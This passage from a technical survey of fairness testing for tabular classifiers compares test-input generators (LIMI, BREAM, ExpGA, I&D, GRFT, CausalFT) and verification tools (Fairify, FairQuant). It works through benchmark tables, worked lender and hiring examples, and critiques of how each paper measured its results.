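To measure naturalness, Xiao and colleagues compared the generated inputs with the original dataset and averaged two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how similar the distribution of each column is. If three job types make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the real records but 40%, 40% and 20% of the generated ones, that column scores 1 − ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8. Numeric columns get a similar score, based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The second measures how similar the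 relationships between pairs of columns are, such as age and income.

The table shows the results for a census network with gender as the protected attribute and a time limit of an hour.

| Generator | Discriminatory inputs | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| SG | 1,806 | 43% |
| Aequitas | 3,484 | 51% |
| ADF | 11,540 | 64% |
| EIDIG | 12,503 | 63% |
| NeuronFair | 12,791 | 64% |
| ExpGA | 40,877 | 41% |
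| LIMI | 86,065 | 81% |

LIMI scored above 80% in all seven tests on neural networks. Its lead in the number of discriminatory inputs found was smaller on random forests and almost disappeared on a medical dataset, where it found 3,958 and SG found 3,865.

The naturalness score is a flawed target because it compares the discriminatory inputs with the whole population, and the people a model discriminates against need not resemble the population. The linear lender's discriminatory applicants all lie in a narrow strip of incomes and debts, so a perfect list of the real people affected would score below 100%. A high score also does not guarantee that both inputs in a pair are realistic. LIMI generates a plausible husband but changes only his sex to create the counterpart, which can therefore be a woman recorded as a husband.

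### Realistic inputs or rare ones

Xiao and colleagues argue that test inputs unlikely to occur in practice, such as a 10-year-old who gets a loan, give a false picture of a model's fairness. A developer who receives thousands of such cases may reasonably ignore them all.

When race changed, the census network changed its decision for 16.3% of real records but only 7.1% of uniformly drawn inputs. When age changed, the figures were 26.9% and 10.7%. Uniform sampling therefore understated the rate for real records by more than half in both cases.

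The retraining results are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues added generated discriminatory inputs equal to 30% of the original dataset and trained the networks again. On the census data with race as the protected attribute, LIMI's inputs reduced the rate of discrimination among real records from 16.3% to 8.6%, while inputs from SG, ADF, NeuronFair and ExpGA reduced it only to between 13.1% and 16.0%. Xiao and colleagues attribute LIMI's advantage to the naturalness of its inputs. But LIMI's inputs also reduced the rate among uniformly drawn inputs, most of which are not natural, from 7.1% to 2.5%, and no other tool got it below 6.1%. The variety of LIMI's inputs could also explain its advantage, because LIMI starts from a new random vector each time, while the other tools collect many neighbours of each discriminatory input they find.

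Requiring realistic test inputs can leave small groups undertested, because a generator trained on past records reproduces the mix of people in them. If few older women applied for loans in the past, the GAN will seldom produce one. The model under test was probably trained on the same records, so it also had the least data on these applicants, and its decisions about them may be the least reliable. GANs can make the shortage worse through mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a limited range of outputs. LIMI uses a GAN designed for imbalanced categories, which should help, but Xiao and colleagues do not report how well it covers small groups.

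The naturalness score would barely change if the generator left out a small group entirely. If the group makes up 1% of the values in one column, omitting it lowers that column's score by 0.01. In a dataset with 13 categorical columns, the overall score drops by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating impossible and rare inputs alike. A tester can exclude a 10-year-old borrower with an explicit rule, and MLCheck accepts such rules as extra constraints for the solver. It can also take each attribute's minimum and maximum from the training data. These rules remove impossible applicants without making a 70-year-old applicant less likely to appear. LIMI is better suited to finding examples that resemble current applicants, provided the records are recent.

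### Copying a model on a limited budget

LIMI needs real records and a million queries before it tests anything. An auditor of an online hiring service may have no records, pay for each query and receive only the predicted class in reply. *Black-Box Fairness Testing with Shadow Models* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BREAM, a tool designed for this situation. BREAM needs only the list of attributes, their allowed values and a limited number of queries.

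1. Draw 500 random inputs and query the model for their classes.
2. Train a small neural network, the shadow model, on the answers.
3. Move each input a short way along the shadow model's gradient, query the real model on the result, and retrain. This places more training data near the decision boundary. BREAM does it twice.
4. Run an ADF-style global and local search with the shadow model's gradients, and query the real model only to check whether an input is discriminatory.
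5. Each time the number of answered queries doubles, divide all the inputs so far into clusters, train a separate shadow model for each cluster, and search more in clusters with a higher share of discriminatory inputs.

Unlike MAFT's estimated gradients, the shadow model's gradients require no queries. BREAM also stops a local search after 160 failures to avoid wasting queries on a poor starting point.

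The last step assumes that discriminatory inputs are unevenly spread. Jiang and colleagues checked this by sampling inputs at random and dividing them into four clusters. For the census model with age as the protected attribute, 14.9% of inputs in one cluster were discriminatory, compared with 0.8% in another.

Each tool then got 50,000 queries to neural networks. SG used a reduced version of its local explanations, with only two samples per attribute.

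| Dataset and protected attribute | SG | Aequitas | ADF (white-box) | BREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 199 | 672 | 8,860 | 9,589 |
| Census Income, gender | 70 | 1,362 | 16,576 | 17,357 |
| Census Income, race | 148 | 1,307 | 11,345 | 11,981 |
| German Credit, age | 577 | 1,609 | 8,984 | 8,024 |
| German Credit, gender | 369 | 1,304 | 16,653 | 15,531 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 642 | 932 | 8,637 | 8,022 |

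BREAM found about ten times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas on average, and 99% as many as ADF, which used the model's real gradients and started from real records. This is the strongest evidence that a surrogate can replace access to a model's internals, because the comparison fixes the number of queries, and an outside auditor can make only a limited number of queries.

However, the evidence covers only one kind of model. Three shadow designs gave totals within 9% of each other, but all three were small neural networks imitating larger ones. BREAM might also work on tree ensembles, because a shadow network has a usable gradient even where a tree ensemble has none, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that defences against model copying could make BREAM less effective.

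### What a wrong copy hides

The two-rule tree from earlier is exactly right about applicants with a debt of 6. Over all incomes from 1 to 200 and debts from 0 to 49, it proposes 250 combinations. Testing these on the real lender confirms 13 and removes the other 237 as false alarms. The lender also discriminates at 237 other combinations, such as an income of 28 and no debt, but testing misses them because the tree never proposes them.

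Retraining has the same bias. When the tree raises a false alarm, MLCheck gets a corrected example to retrain it on, but when the tree misses discrimination, MLCheck doesn't query the model and so gets no correction. New examples may happen to improve the tree elsewhere, for instance by showing that debt matters, but MLCheck doesn't target the places where the tree wrongly predicts equal treatment.

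High accuracy does not prevent misses either, because a surrogate that leaves out rare discrimination loses little accuracy. Suppose a surrogate ignores s and gives everyone the answer that the lender gives at s = 0. It is wrong only about the 250 discriminatory inputs with s = 1, so it agrees with the lender on 98.75% of the 20,000 inputs. But it contains no discrimination, so a search of it would propose nothing. A tree-learning algorithm may well produce such a surrogate, because it chooses the splits that reduce error most, and a split on s would correct at most 1.25% of the answers.

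In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues say that a key challenge is assessing how accurately an extracted tree represents the original model. Even a good assessment of overall accuracy would not be enough for fairness testing, which depends on how accurately the tree captures the protected attribute's effect near the decision boundary.

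MLCheck's results show such misses in practice. In a model trained with a method designed to avoid discrimination, MLCheck found no discriminatory pairs on either dataset when it used a decision tree as the surrogate. With a neural network as the surrogate, it found about 6 per run on the census data and 20 on German Credit. For a second fairness-aware method on German Credit, it found 121 pairs with the tree and none with the network. A tester who used only one surrogate could therefore have wrongly concluded that a model doesn't discriminate.

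AFT has the same weakness. On a tree ensemble for German Credit with age as the protected attribute, it found 66 discriminatory inputs in an hour, while ExpGA found 1,930. On one LSAC model, AFT and SG found none, although other methods found some. Zhao and colleagues say that a single tree often fails to capture a complex model, and suggest using an ensemble as the surrogate.

Finding many discriminatory inputs does not show that the surrogate was accurate. LIMI's flat boundary fitted the German Credit network worst. The boundary's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random approved applicant above a random refused one, was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Yet LIMI found more discriminatory inputs on this network than on any other, 261,504 with age as the protected attribute. Changing age changed the network's decision for 42% of randomly drawn inputs, so almost any search would have succeeded.

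*Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) notes that no test can prove that a model never discriminates. Using a surrogate adds another risk, because when Z3 finds no discriminatory pair, its proof applies only to the surrogate, and the original model may still discriminate.

A tester can estimate how much a surrogate misses by drawing inputs uniformly at random, checking them on the real model, and counting how many of the discriminatory ones the surrogate also flags. For the lender, 2,000 draws would give about 50 discriminatory inputs, and the two-rule tree would flag about 3 of them, or 5%. At a discrimination rate of 0.04%, finding 50 would take about 125,000 draws, more than twice BREAM's budget.

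## Genetic search and where to spend the query budget

A surrogate model can miss discrimination that it did not reproduce, and gradients cannot guide a search on a decision tree. A genetic algorithm avoids both problems because it queries the model under test directly, needs only output probabilities, and can change several attributes by large amounts at once. It needs many queries, however, so the tester has to decide which records to start from, how to divide the queries between global and local search, and which attributes to vary.

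### Combining rows of a table

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate rows and improves it over several generations. In each generation it gives every row a fitness score and selects high-scoring rows as parents. It then creates offspring by exchanging some of the parents' values (crossover) and altering a few values at random (mutation).

In fairness testing, fitness usually measures how far the model's output moves when the protected attribute changes. Take the lender from the section on gradients, which approves when

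score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.5 × s + 0.3 × (2s − 1) × children − 3

is above 0. An applicant's fitness is the gap between the approval probabilities at s = 0 and s = 1. In the table, two parents exchange their numbers of children, and a mutation then lowers the first offspring's debt by one.

| Row | Income | Debt | Children | Scores at s = 0 and s = 1 | Fitness | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
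| Parent A | 30 | 6 | 0 | −1.2, −0.7 | 0.10 | No |
| Parent B | 20 | 8 | 3 | −3.5, −1.2 | 0.20 | No |
| Offspring 1 | 30 | 6 | 3 | −2.1, 0.2 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Offspring 2 | 20 | 8 | 0 | −2.6, −2.1 | 0.04 | No |
| Offspring 1 after mutation | 30 | 5 | 3 | −1.9, 0.4 | 0.47 | Yes |

The first offspring is discriminatory, although neither parent is. Genetic search favours attributes such as the number of children because they raise the fitness, while ADF's global search skips them.

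Fitness is only an indirect guide to discrimination, though. The two versions of an applicant with an income of 45, no debt and two children have approval probabilities of 0.71 and 0.93, which gives a fitness of 0.22, but the lender approves both. A childless applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 6 is discriminatory but has a fitness of only 0.12. If a model returns only classes, every candidate that isn't discriminatory has a fitness of zero, so selection cannot help until the search finds a discriminatory candidate by chance.

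### ExpGA: one population from many records

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, introduced ExpGA, which uses LIME's explanations to choose the initial population.

1. Run LIME on a record and rank its attributes by their importance to the prediction.
2. Keep the record as a seed if the protected attribute ranks high enough.
3. Put all the seeds into one population and select parents with probability proportional to fitness.
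4. Exchange a run of neighbouring attributes between pairs of parents, at a crossover rate of 0.9.
5. Alter each non-protected attribute with probability 0.05, check the new rows against their counterparts, and return to step 3.

The seed filter can admit records in which the protected attribute is not one of the main reasons for the decision. Fan and colleagues set the cut-off so that about a fifth of records would pass, which meant accepting a protected attribute ranked as low as 7th of 13 in importance on Census Income and 14th of 20 on German Credit. In a typical seed, sex or age still matters more than it does for most people.

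They ran each tool for an hour. ADF needs gradients, so it could test only the neural networks.

| Dataset and model, gender protected | Aequitas | SG | ADF | ExpGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, neural network | 1,797 | 871 | 24,974 | 141,049 |
| Census Income, random forest | 1,210 | 595 | – | 156,259 |
| Census Income, support vector machine | 386 | 0 | – | 145,226 |
| German Credit, neural network | 1,596 | 1,321 | 8,052 | 65,009 |
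| German Credit, random forest | 148 | 2,192 | – | 4,247 |

The random forest results matter most to a tester who cannot use gradients. On the census neural network, ExpGA found nearly six times as many discriminatory inputs as ADF, mainly because it was faster. In an hour, ExpGA checked 491,323 candidates and ADF checked 116,119. Of these, 28.7% were discriminatory for ExpGA and 21.5% for ADF. At these rates, ExpGA would find about a third more than ADF from the same number of candidates. The candidate count excludes the queries that LIME used to explain the records.

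The genetic steps seem to help. When Fan and colleagues kept the same seeds but explored from them at random, no more than 6% of candidates were discriminatory, and each discriminatory one took about six times as long to find.

Other researchers have found far fewer discriminatory inputs with ExpGA. In a later comparison by Quan and colleagues, it found 2,831 on a census network with gender protected and only 33 with race protected, whereas Fan and colleagues had reported 30,171 for race. The later runs were long, averaging about six hours on ordinary models. The networks and settings differed, but a gap this large makes any single total for ExpGA hard to rely on.

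### Starting from records that already fail

Most generators pick their seeds at random or take them in turn from clusters of similar records, and few of those seeds are themselves discriminatory. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) proposed I&D, a method for choosing better seeds, in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*.

I&D changes the protected attribute in every training record, keeps the labels, and trains a second model of the same design on the altered data. If the original model adds 0.5 to the score for s = 1, the second should add it for s = 0. I&D then checks the records on which the two models disagree, because these are likely to be discriminatory. It explains each failure with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the attributes, and clusters the failures by explanation. It takes seeds from each cluster in turn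 so that they represent different reasons for failing.

Averaged over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, 41.5% of I&D's seeds were discriminatory, compared with 11.2% of clustered seeds and 4.1% of random seeds. Training the second model and choosing the seeds took 2.7 seconds.

Ma and colleagues then gave the seeds to four existing generators, with limits of 100 seeds and 100 local steps from each discriminatory input. The average number of discriminatory inputs rose from 1,803 to 3,038, but the benefit was uneven:

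| Generator | Own seeds | I&D seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
| SG | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

Aequitas accounts for almost two-thirds of the total increase. Its global search is random, so a good starting point helps it most. ADF and EIDIG can often move an ordinary seed to the decision boundary themselves, so better seeds mainly save them that work.

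If an attribute has two values, a tester can get the same seeds more simply by querying the original model on each record's counterpart. The second model's prediction for a record should match the original model's prediction for the counterpart, so there is no need to train a second model. Checking all 32,561 census records this way takes about 65,000 queries and identifies the discriminatory ones exactly. Training a second model makes more sense when queries are expensive or when an attribute, such as age, has many possible values. But it requires the training data and enough knowledge of the original model to train a similar one, which an outside auditor seldom has.

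The evidence that these seeds improve retraining is weaker. After retraining with I&D's inputs, 29% fewer discriminatory inputs remained than after retraining with the tools' usual inputs. But the test set for each comparison combined the inputs the generator had found with and without I&D. For Aequitas on Census Income with age protected, 87 inputs came from the ordinary version and 4,324 from the I&D version, so the model retrained with I&D's inputs had already trained on about 98% of its test set. The comparison is fairer for ADF, whose two versions contributed similar numbers of inputs, and there the reduction was 23%.

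Compared with using the second model alone, clustering the failures by explanation further lowered the number remaining by 11% to 45%, depending on the generator.

Searching from seeds chosen this way suits a small query budget, but like any search that starts from real failures, it leaves fewer queries for regions where no record fails.

### More starting points or longer local searches

The usual settings allow up to 1,000 steps of local search from each discriminatory input found in the global phase. Quan and colleagues tested whether this is a good use of the budget by dividing a fixed total of 100,000 local steps among different numbers of starting points.

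| Starting points × steps from each | EIDIG | ADF | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 15,438 | 17,694 | 13,232 |
| 200 × 500 | 19,332 | 21,623 | 16,223 |
| 400 × 250 | 23,058 | 25,341 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 24,834 | 27,525 | 20,984 |

Spreading the steps over 500 starting points instead of 100 increased the totals by 56% to 61%, as one would expect if a long local search keeps returning to inputs it has already counted. The gains shrink as starting points are added. For EIDIG, the first doubling added 25% and the second 19%. The experiment stops at 500 starting points, so it doesn't show which division of the steps is best.

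It also leaves out the computation needed to find the starting points, which Quan and colleagues consider minimal. That is about right for an ordinary census model. EIDIG reached a discriminatory input from 526 of 1,000 seeds, so 500 starting points would take about 950 seeds and at most 9,500 rounds of global search. But on a census model retrained to be fairer, EIDIG succeeded from 66 of 1,000 seeds. Getting 500 starting points there could take 76,000 rounds, nearly as many as the whole local budget. The advice to favour the global phase still holds for such a model, but following it can take much more computation.

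### GRFT

Quan and colleagues built their own generator, GRFT (Genetic-Random Fairness Testing), around this result. It uses a genetic algorithm for the global phase and a plain random search for the local phase, and needs only the model's output probabilities. The fitness of an input x is

fitness(x) = Σ<sub>k</sub> ‖f(x) − f(x<sub>k</sub>)‖₁,

where the x<sub>k</sub> are the counterparts of x, f gives the class probabilities, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between them. The global phase treats each seed separately.

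1. Make a population of 100 rows by moving some of the seed's non-protected attributes up or down by as much as 5 units. Clip any value that leaves its allowed range.
2. Calculate each row's fitness and check whether it is discriminatory. If any are, return all of them and go to the next seed.
3. Otherwise keep the fittest row and replace the others. To choose each parent, draw three rows at random from the fittest tenth of the population and take the best.
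4. Cross the two parents, then mutate three non-protected attributes of the offspring, each operation at a rate of 0.5.
5. Return to step 2, for at most ten generations.

The local phase starts from each discriminatory row and moves one randomly chosen attribute up or down by one unit. If the new row is discriminatory, the search continues from there. If not, the search goes back to the previous row, which Aequitas does not do, and tries again.

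GRFT's global phase returns every discriminatory row in the population, whereas ADF and EIDIG get at most one starting point from each seed. On ordinary census models, GRFT's global phase produced an average of 5,072 starting points from 1,000 seeds.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the genetic algorithm. The first population consists of 100 random variants of the seed, and the search ends if any of them is discriminatory. If a model discriminates on 7% of the inputs around a seed, the chance of at least one hit among 100 variants is above 99.9%, so the search would almost never reach selection and crossover. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is only 39%, so the search would usually continue to later generations. Quan and colleagues compared their global phase with those of EIDIG and NeuronFair, but not with trying 100 random variants of each seed.

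### What the GRFT comparison measures

The main benchmark covered one neural network for each of the five usual datasets and 16 combinations of protected attributes. Every tool ran with the usual limits on seeds, global rounds and local steps.

| Generator | Discriminatory inputs, average | Time, average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 140,958 | 40,573 |
| EIDIG | 145,420 | 11,457 |
| NeuronFair | 138,038 | 33,528 |
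| ExpGA | 13,827 | 22,035 |
| LIMI | 11,849 | 1,560 |
| GRFT | 358,843 | 68 |

GRFT found about two and a half times as many discriminatory inputs as EIDIG in less than a hundredth of the time. Quan and colleagues write that GRFT found the most for every combination of dataset and protected attributes, but their results show that it did so for 14 of 16. On Bank Marketing with age protected, GRFT found 138,389 and EIDIG found 257,761. On Census Income with age and race protected together, GRFT found 285,600, fewer than ADF, EIDIG or NeuronFair. In *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, the same researchers claim only that GRFT led for most combinations, which is accurate.

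The census result is also odd because GRFT found more discriminatory inputs, 496,374, on the same model when only age was protected. Every one of those remains discriminatory when the tester may also change race, so the true number cannot have fallen. The same thing happened on German Credit, where adding gender to age lowered GRFT's total from 497,263 to 336,819. These drops must come from the search, so a total of several hundred thousand can still be far from complete.

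Equal limits on seeds and iterations also allowed different numbers of queries. With gender as the protected attribute, each candidate takes two queries, so one generation of 100 takes 200 and ten generations take 2,000. A round of ADF needs two predictions and two gradients. The difference is even larger in the local phase, because each starting point allows another 1,000 steps. On Census Income, GRFT's 5,072 starting points allowed about 5.1 million local steps, while EIDIG's 526 allowed about 526,000.

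GRFT therefore took nearly ten times as many local steps as EIDIG to find 2.5 times as many discriminatory inputs. It found roughly 9 for every 100 local steps, while EIDIG found 37. GRFT is probably less efficient partly because starting points from the same seed are close together, so their local searches overlap.

Another experiment on Census Income separated the two phases by combining GRFT with parts of the other tools. This time each starting point got 100 local steps.

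| Global phase | Local phase | Discriminatory inputs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRFT | GRFT (random) | 13,079 | 1.79 |
| GRFT | EIDIG | 23,039 | 705.82 |
| GRFT | NeuronFair | 19,738 | 2,496.92 |
| EIDIG | GRFT (random) | 2,340 | 22.43 |
| NeuronFair | GRFT (random) | 1,944 | 28.58 |

With the same global phase, EIDIG's local search found 76% more discriminatory inputs than random local search, so gradients still help where the tester can use them. Replacing GRFT's global phase with EIDIG's had a much larger effect, reducing the total from 13,079 to 2,340. This supports the emphasis on the global phase, although the extra starting points again came with more steps.

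The speed figures need similar care. EIDIG's local search took about 390 times as long as the random local search for the same number of steps. Calculating gradients takes too little time to explain the whole gap. GRFT also processes all its seeds in batches, while the other programs process theirs one at a time. Quan and colleagues say that batching is difficult for gradient-guided searches, but neural network software routinely calculates gradients in batches during training. Rewriting EIDIG to use batches might close much of the gap.

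GRFT is still an attractive choice for a developer testing a model on a local machine, where predictions cost almost nothing. It is less attractive for an auditor who pays for each query, because its local phase on the census model would use about ten million queries with a two-valued attribute. The 50,000 queries that Jiang and colleagues allowed BREAM would cover only 25 full local searches, with none left for anything else.

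The tools also appear to search different parts of the input space. When Quan and colleagues compared their outputs on Census Income, GRFT had found 72,729 discriminatory inputs that ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair had not, and the tools had only 259 in common. So a tester who has run one generator has probably seen only a small part of what the others would find.

### When a model looks fair because the search is weak

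Generators find plenty of discriminatory inputs on ordinary models, so the choice of generator matters little there. It matters more when a developer has tried to repair a model and wants to know whether the repair worked.

One simple repair is to add a copy of each training record with the protected attribute changed and the label unchanged, then retrain. The model learns that the attribute doesn't affect the label. The table shows what each generator found after retraining, averaged over the protected attributes of each dataset.

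| Dataset | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | ExpGA | LIMI | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 534 | 442 | 681 | 326 | 884 | 7,284 |
| Bank Marketing | 829 | 558 | 602 | 418 | 1,504 | 7,931 |
| German Credit | 3,237 | 2,980 | 8,307 | 1,382 | 4,527 | 14,773 |
| COMPAS | 9 | 10 | 7 | 155 | 25 | 241 |
| LSAC | 287 | 211 | 457 | 821 | 184 | 5,858 |
| Average | 979 | 840 | 2,011 | 620 | 1,425 | 7,217 |

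On the repaired COMPAS model, ADF found 9 discriminatory inputs and GRFT found 241, so a developer who tested only with ADF might reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved. On Census Income, EIDIG's total fell from 194,055 before the repair to 442 after it, a 439-fold reduction, while GRFT's total fell 65-fold. The repair clearly helped, but the measured improvement depends on the search tool, and even GRFT's totals are lower bounds.

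Quan and colleagues suggest that models closer to fairness have smoother gradients, which give gradient-based tools less guidance. This would explain why, on average, LIMI beat ADF and EIDIG on these models after finding less than a tenth as many discriminatory inputs on ordinary ones. But *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models* reports that LIMI's GANs were often too unstable to produce a usable boundary. On that paper's ordinary German Credit model, with age as the protected attribute, LIMI found no discriminatory inputs, although Xiao and colleagues had reported 261,504 for the same combination on their own network.

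Other generators also found more discriminatory inputs than GRFT on some repaired models, in 7 of the 28 combinations of repair method and dataset that gave usable results across six repair methods. GRFT trailed by the most on COMPAS after a repair called Faire, which suppresses the neurons most closely tied to protected attributes. ExpGA found 4,021 discriminatory inputs on that model, and GRFT found 468. Running two unrelated generators on a repaired model is therefore safer than relying on the one with the best average.

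A total of zero can be misleading in another way. One repair method trained the network to predict the label while hiding the protected attribute from a second classifier. On German Credit and COMPAS, no generator found a single discriminatory input in the resulting models, because they gave everyone the same answer. Their accuracy was 67% and 53%. On the three remaining datasets the repair made things worse, with ADF finding about 1.6 times as many discriminatory inputs as before. (The paper's figure of 2.24 compares an average over these three datasets with one that includes all five.)

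Converting a model for use on a phone can also undo part of a repair. Quan and colleagues quantised the retrained models, storing their numbers at lower precision. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, GRFT's total rose from 16,572 to 62,142. The totals changed little on most of the other datasets, but the German Credit result is reason enough to test the version that will run on the phone.

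GRFT's own repair adds its fitness formula to the training loss, which penalises the model whenever a training record and its counterparts get different outputs. GRFT then found an average of 2,851 discriminatory inputs, 60.5% fewer than after retraining with changed copies, and average accuracy dropped only from 80.4% to 79.8%. However, the repair minimises the same quantity that guides GRFT's search. If it flattens that quantity without removing every changed decision, the search becomes weaker, which may explain some of the reduction. Most of the other tools also found little in these models, but ExpGA still found 602 discriminatory inputs on Census Income, more than the 326 it found after retraining with changed copies.

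### Choosing which attributes to vary

The generators described so far treat all non-protected attributes as equally promising or weight them by the model's response. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen instead look for relationships in the training data. Adding their framework, CausalFT, to an existing generator takes about 50 to 100 lines of code.

CausalFT begins by estimating a causal graph with LiNGAM, a method that treats each attribute as a linear function of its causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve. Among the attributes that the graph shows as direct effects of the protected one, it picks a single companion, using the score

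effect = θ × average of |P(y | do(S = α)) − P(y | do(C = β))|,

where S is the protected attribute, C is the possible companion, and θ is the estimated strength of the link between them. The average runs over their possible values α and β, and "do" means setting an attribute to a value instead of merely observing it. On Census Income, the companion is relationship for sex, marital status for age, and native country for race.

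The generator then uses a relaxed definition of a discriminatory pair. The two rows may differ in the protected attribute, the companion or both, as long as all other attributes match and the predicted classes differ. The generator alters only the other attributes, which keeps a variety of combinations, such as young and single or old and married, in the search.

Many of the resulting pairs fail the strict definition, so CausalFT tries to repair them at the end. One such pair was a separated man and a married woman whose other attributes matched. It could not show discrimination by sex, because marital status might explain the different predictions. CausalFT then found a married man in the test data who matched the woman in everything but sex. The model gave these two people different predictions, so the new pair satisfies the strict definition.

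The paper reports that about 24% of pairs are invalid, although its own counts imply between 13% and 23%. It also reports that about 81% of the invalid pairs could be repaired.

Du and Chen tested CausalFT with six generators and four models on eight datasets. It brought a statistically significant improvement in 1,209 of 1,296 cases, or 93%. Each case is a combination of model, generator, dataset, protected attribute and metric, and only one of the three metrics counts discriminatory inputs. The other two measure gaps between groups among the generated rows, which reflect what the generator produced rather than how the model treats a population. Two-thirds of the cases therefore provide little evidence about whether CausalFT finds more individual failures.

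When the metric does count them, the gains are modest. The largest gain the paper highlights is on a Dutch census dataset, where NeuronFair found 3,440 discriminatory inputs among 10,000 generated rows with CausalFT and 3,020 without it. For a census network with gender as the protected attribute, ADF's count rose from 2,720 to 2,840 with CausalFT, but ExpGA's fell from 2,670 to 2,490. CausalFT added at most about 270 seconds of running time.

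Choosing the companion by causal effect also worked better than choosing it by correlation in 64% of the cases, and about equally well in most of the rest. This shows that the choice matters, but not that the graph is correct. In the fitted census graph, age affects marital status and marital status affects sex, and the second link cannot be literally true. The score compares the effects of changing each of two attributes separately and never changes both together, so it does not directly measure the interaction that motivates the method. It is safer to treat the graph as a useful way of ranking attributes.

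The reported counts are also inconsistent with the paper's rule that a pair counts only if one of its members is a real test record. German Credit leaves about 300 test records, so with a two-valued gender attribute there can be at most about 300 strict pairs. The paper reports an average of about 2,440 for the generators without CausalFT. The experiments must have used a looser rule or counted something else, which makes it hard to say how realistic the extra discriminatory inputs are.

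The relaxed definition can count legitimate decisions as discrimination. The adjusted comparisons discussed earlier also change a second attribute, as when "husband" becomes "wife" because sex has changed, but they follow a stated rule about which values belong together. CausalFT lets the companion take any allowed value, and the two rows need to differ in only one of the two attributes. On German Credit, the companion for gender is the size of the loan. Two women who ask for different amounts would therefore form a relaxed discriminatory pair if the model approved one and refused the other, even though a credit model is supposed to consider loan size. The relaxed definition can guide a search, but a tester has to discard every pair that fails the strict definition before counting anything as discrimination.

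## Checking the search against a complete count

The number of discriminatory inputs a generator finds does not show how many it missed. Quantitative verification addresses this by computing the discrimination rate over the whole input domain, or bounds on it, and proving the result correct. It runs a solver on a formula that encodes the model, so the tester needs the model's weights or trees, which an outside auditor rarely has.

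### Two copies of one model

MLCheck searches for discriminatory pairs by writing out a surrogate model's formula twice, once for each member of the pair. Verification tools encode the real model instead, so when the solver proves that no such pair exists, the proof applies to the real model.

For the linear lender from the first section, the two copies reduce to

0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 3 ≤ 0 and 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.5 − 3 > 0.

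A solver might return an income of 40 and a debt of 6. If the lender gave s no weight, the 0.5 would disappear, and the same number would have to be both above 0 and not above 0. The solver would report a contradiction, which proves that the lender has no discriminatory applicants at any income or debt.

Neural networks are much harder. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive, so with n neurons the solver may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Biswas and Rajan (2022) gave the solver Z3 the formulas for 25 networks, and it settled only one of them within 30 hours. Their tool, Fairify, makes the problem smaller before passing it to the solver.

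1. Divide the input domain into regions by limiting the range of each attribute. This gave 510 regions for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Census Income.
2. In each region, remove the neurons that always output zero there.
3. Give the solver the two-copy formula for the reduced network and allow it 100 seconds.
4. If it runs out of time, also remove neurons that never became active in 1,000 simulated runs and whose values look negligible, then allow another 100 seconds.

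The second step works because many neurons are inactive in any one region. Suppose a neuron's input is 0.2 × age − 0.5 × weekly hours. In a region with ages from 20 to 29 and hours from 51 to 60, the largest possible input is 0.2 × 29 − 0.5 × 51 = −19.7, so the neuron always outputs zero and removing it changes nothing. The fourth step doesn't guarantee that trimming leaves the network's output unchanged. A proof that relies on this step therefore applies to the trimmed network, not the original, and Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the trimmed one instead.

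The 25 networks had 10 to 318 neurons. With 30 minutes for each, Fairify settled 19, and an hour-long run with smaller regions settled three of the remaining six. All 22 discriminated, and Fairify certified no network as a whole. An ordinary generator could also have found a discriminatory pair for these networks, so the solver's contribution is the list of regions that contain none. On one German Credit network, Fairify certified 199 of the 201 regions and found a discriminatory pair in each of the other two. On the census networks, it settled at most 5% of the 16,000 regions.

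### Ranges, splits and undecided regions

A single discriminatory pair proves that a region contains discrimination, but does not show how much of the region is affected. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) estimate the affected share by calculating ranges of outputs. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes this kind of approximation as the typical way to check an entire domain.

Kim and colleagues use a small hiring network as an example. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, sex (0 for women, 1 for men) and experience from 0 to 5 years, which makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs that differ only in sex.

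h₁ = ReLU(2 × interview + 0.5 × sex + 1.2 × experience)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2 × interview + 0.7 × sex + 0.4 × experience)

output = 0.2 × h₁ − h₂

The network accepts an applicant when the output is above 0. FairQuant calculates one range of outputs for the women in a region and another for the men. If both ranges lie above 0, or both below it, the region contains no discrimination. If one lies entirely above and the other entirely below, every applicant in the region is discriminatory. Otherwise the region is undecided, and FairQuant splits it in two.

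For the whole domain, the output ranges from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so the result is undecided. FairQuant then splits on the interview score, because that attribute can change the output most. For scores of 4 and 5, the range is 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Both ranges are above 0, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Another split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3. The remaining 40% are undecided, so the discrimination rate is at most 40%. Checking these 12 pairs by hand shows that six are discriminatory, counting an output of exactly 0 as a rejection, so the true rate is 20%.

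Real domains need far more splits. FairQuant stops after 20, when a region covers about a millionth of the domain. From the 15th split on, it also draws up to 10 random inputs from each undecided region and stops splitting the region if any of them is discriminatory.
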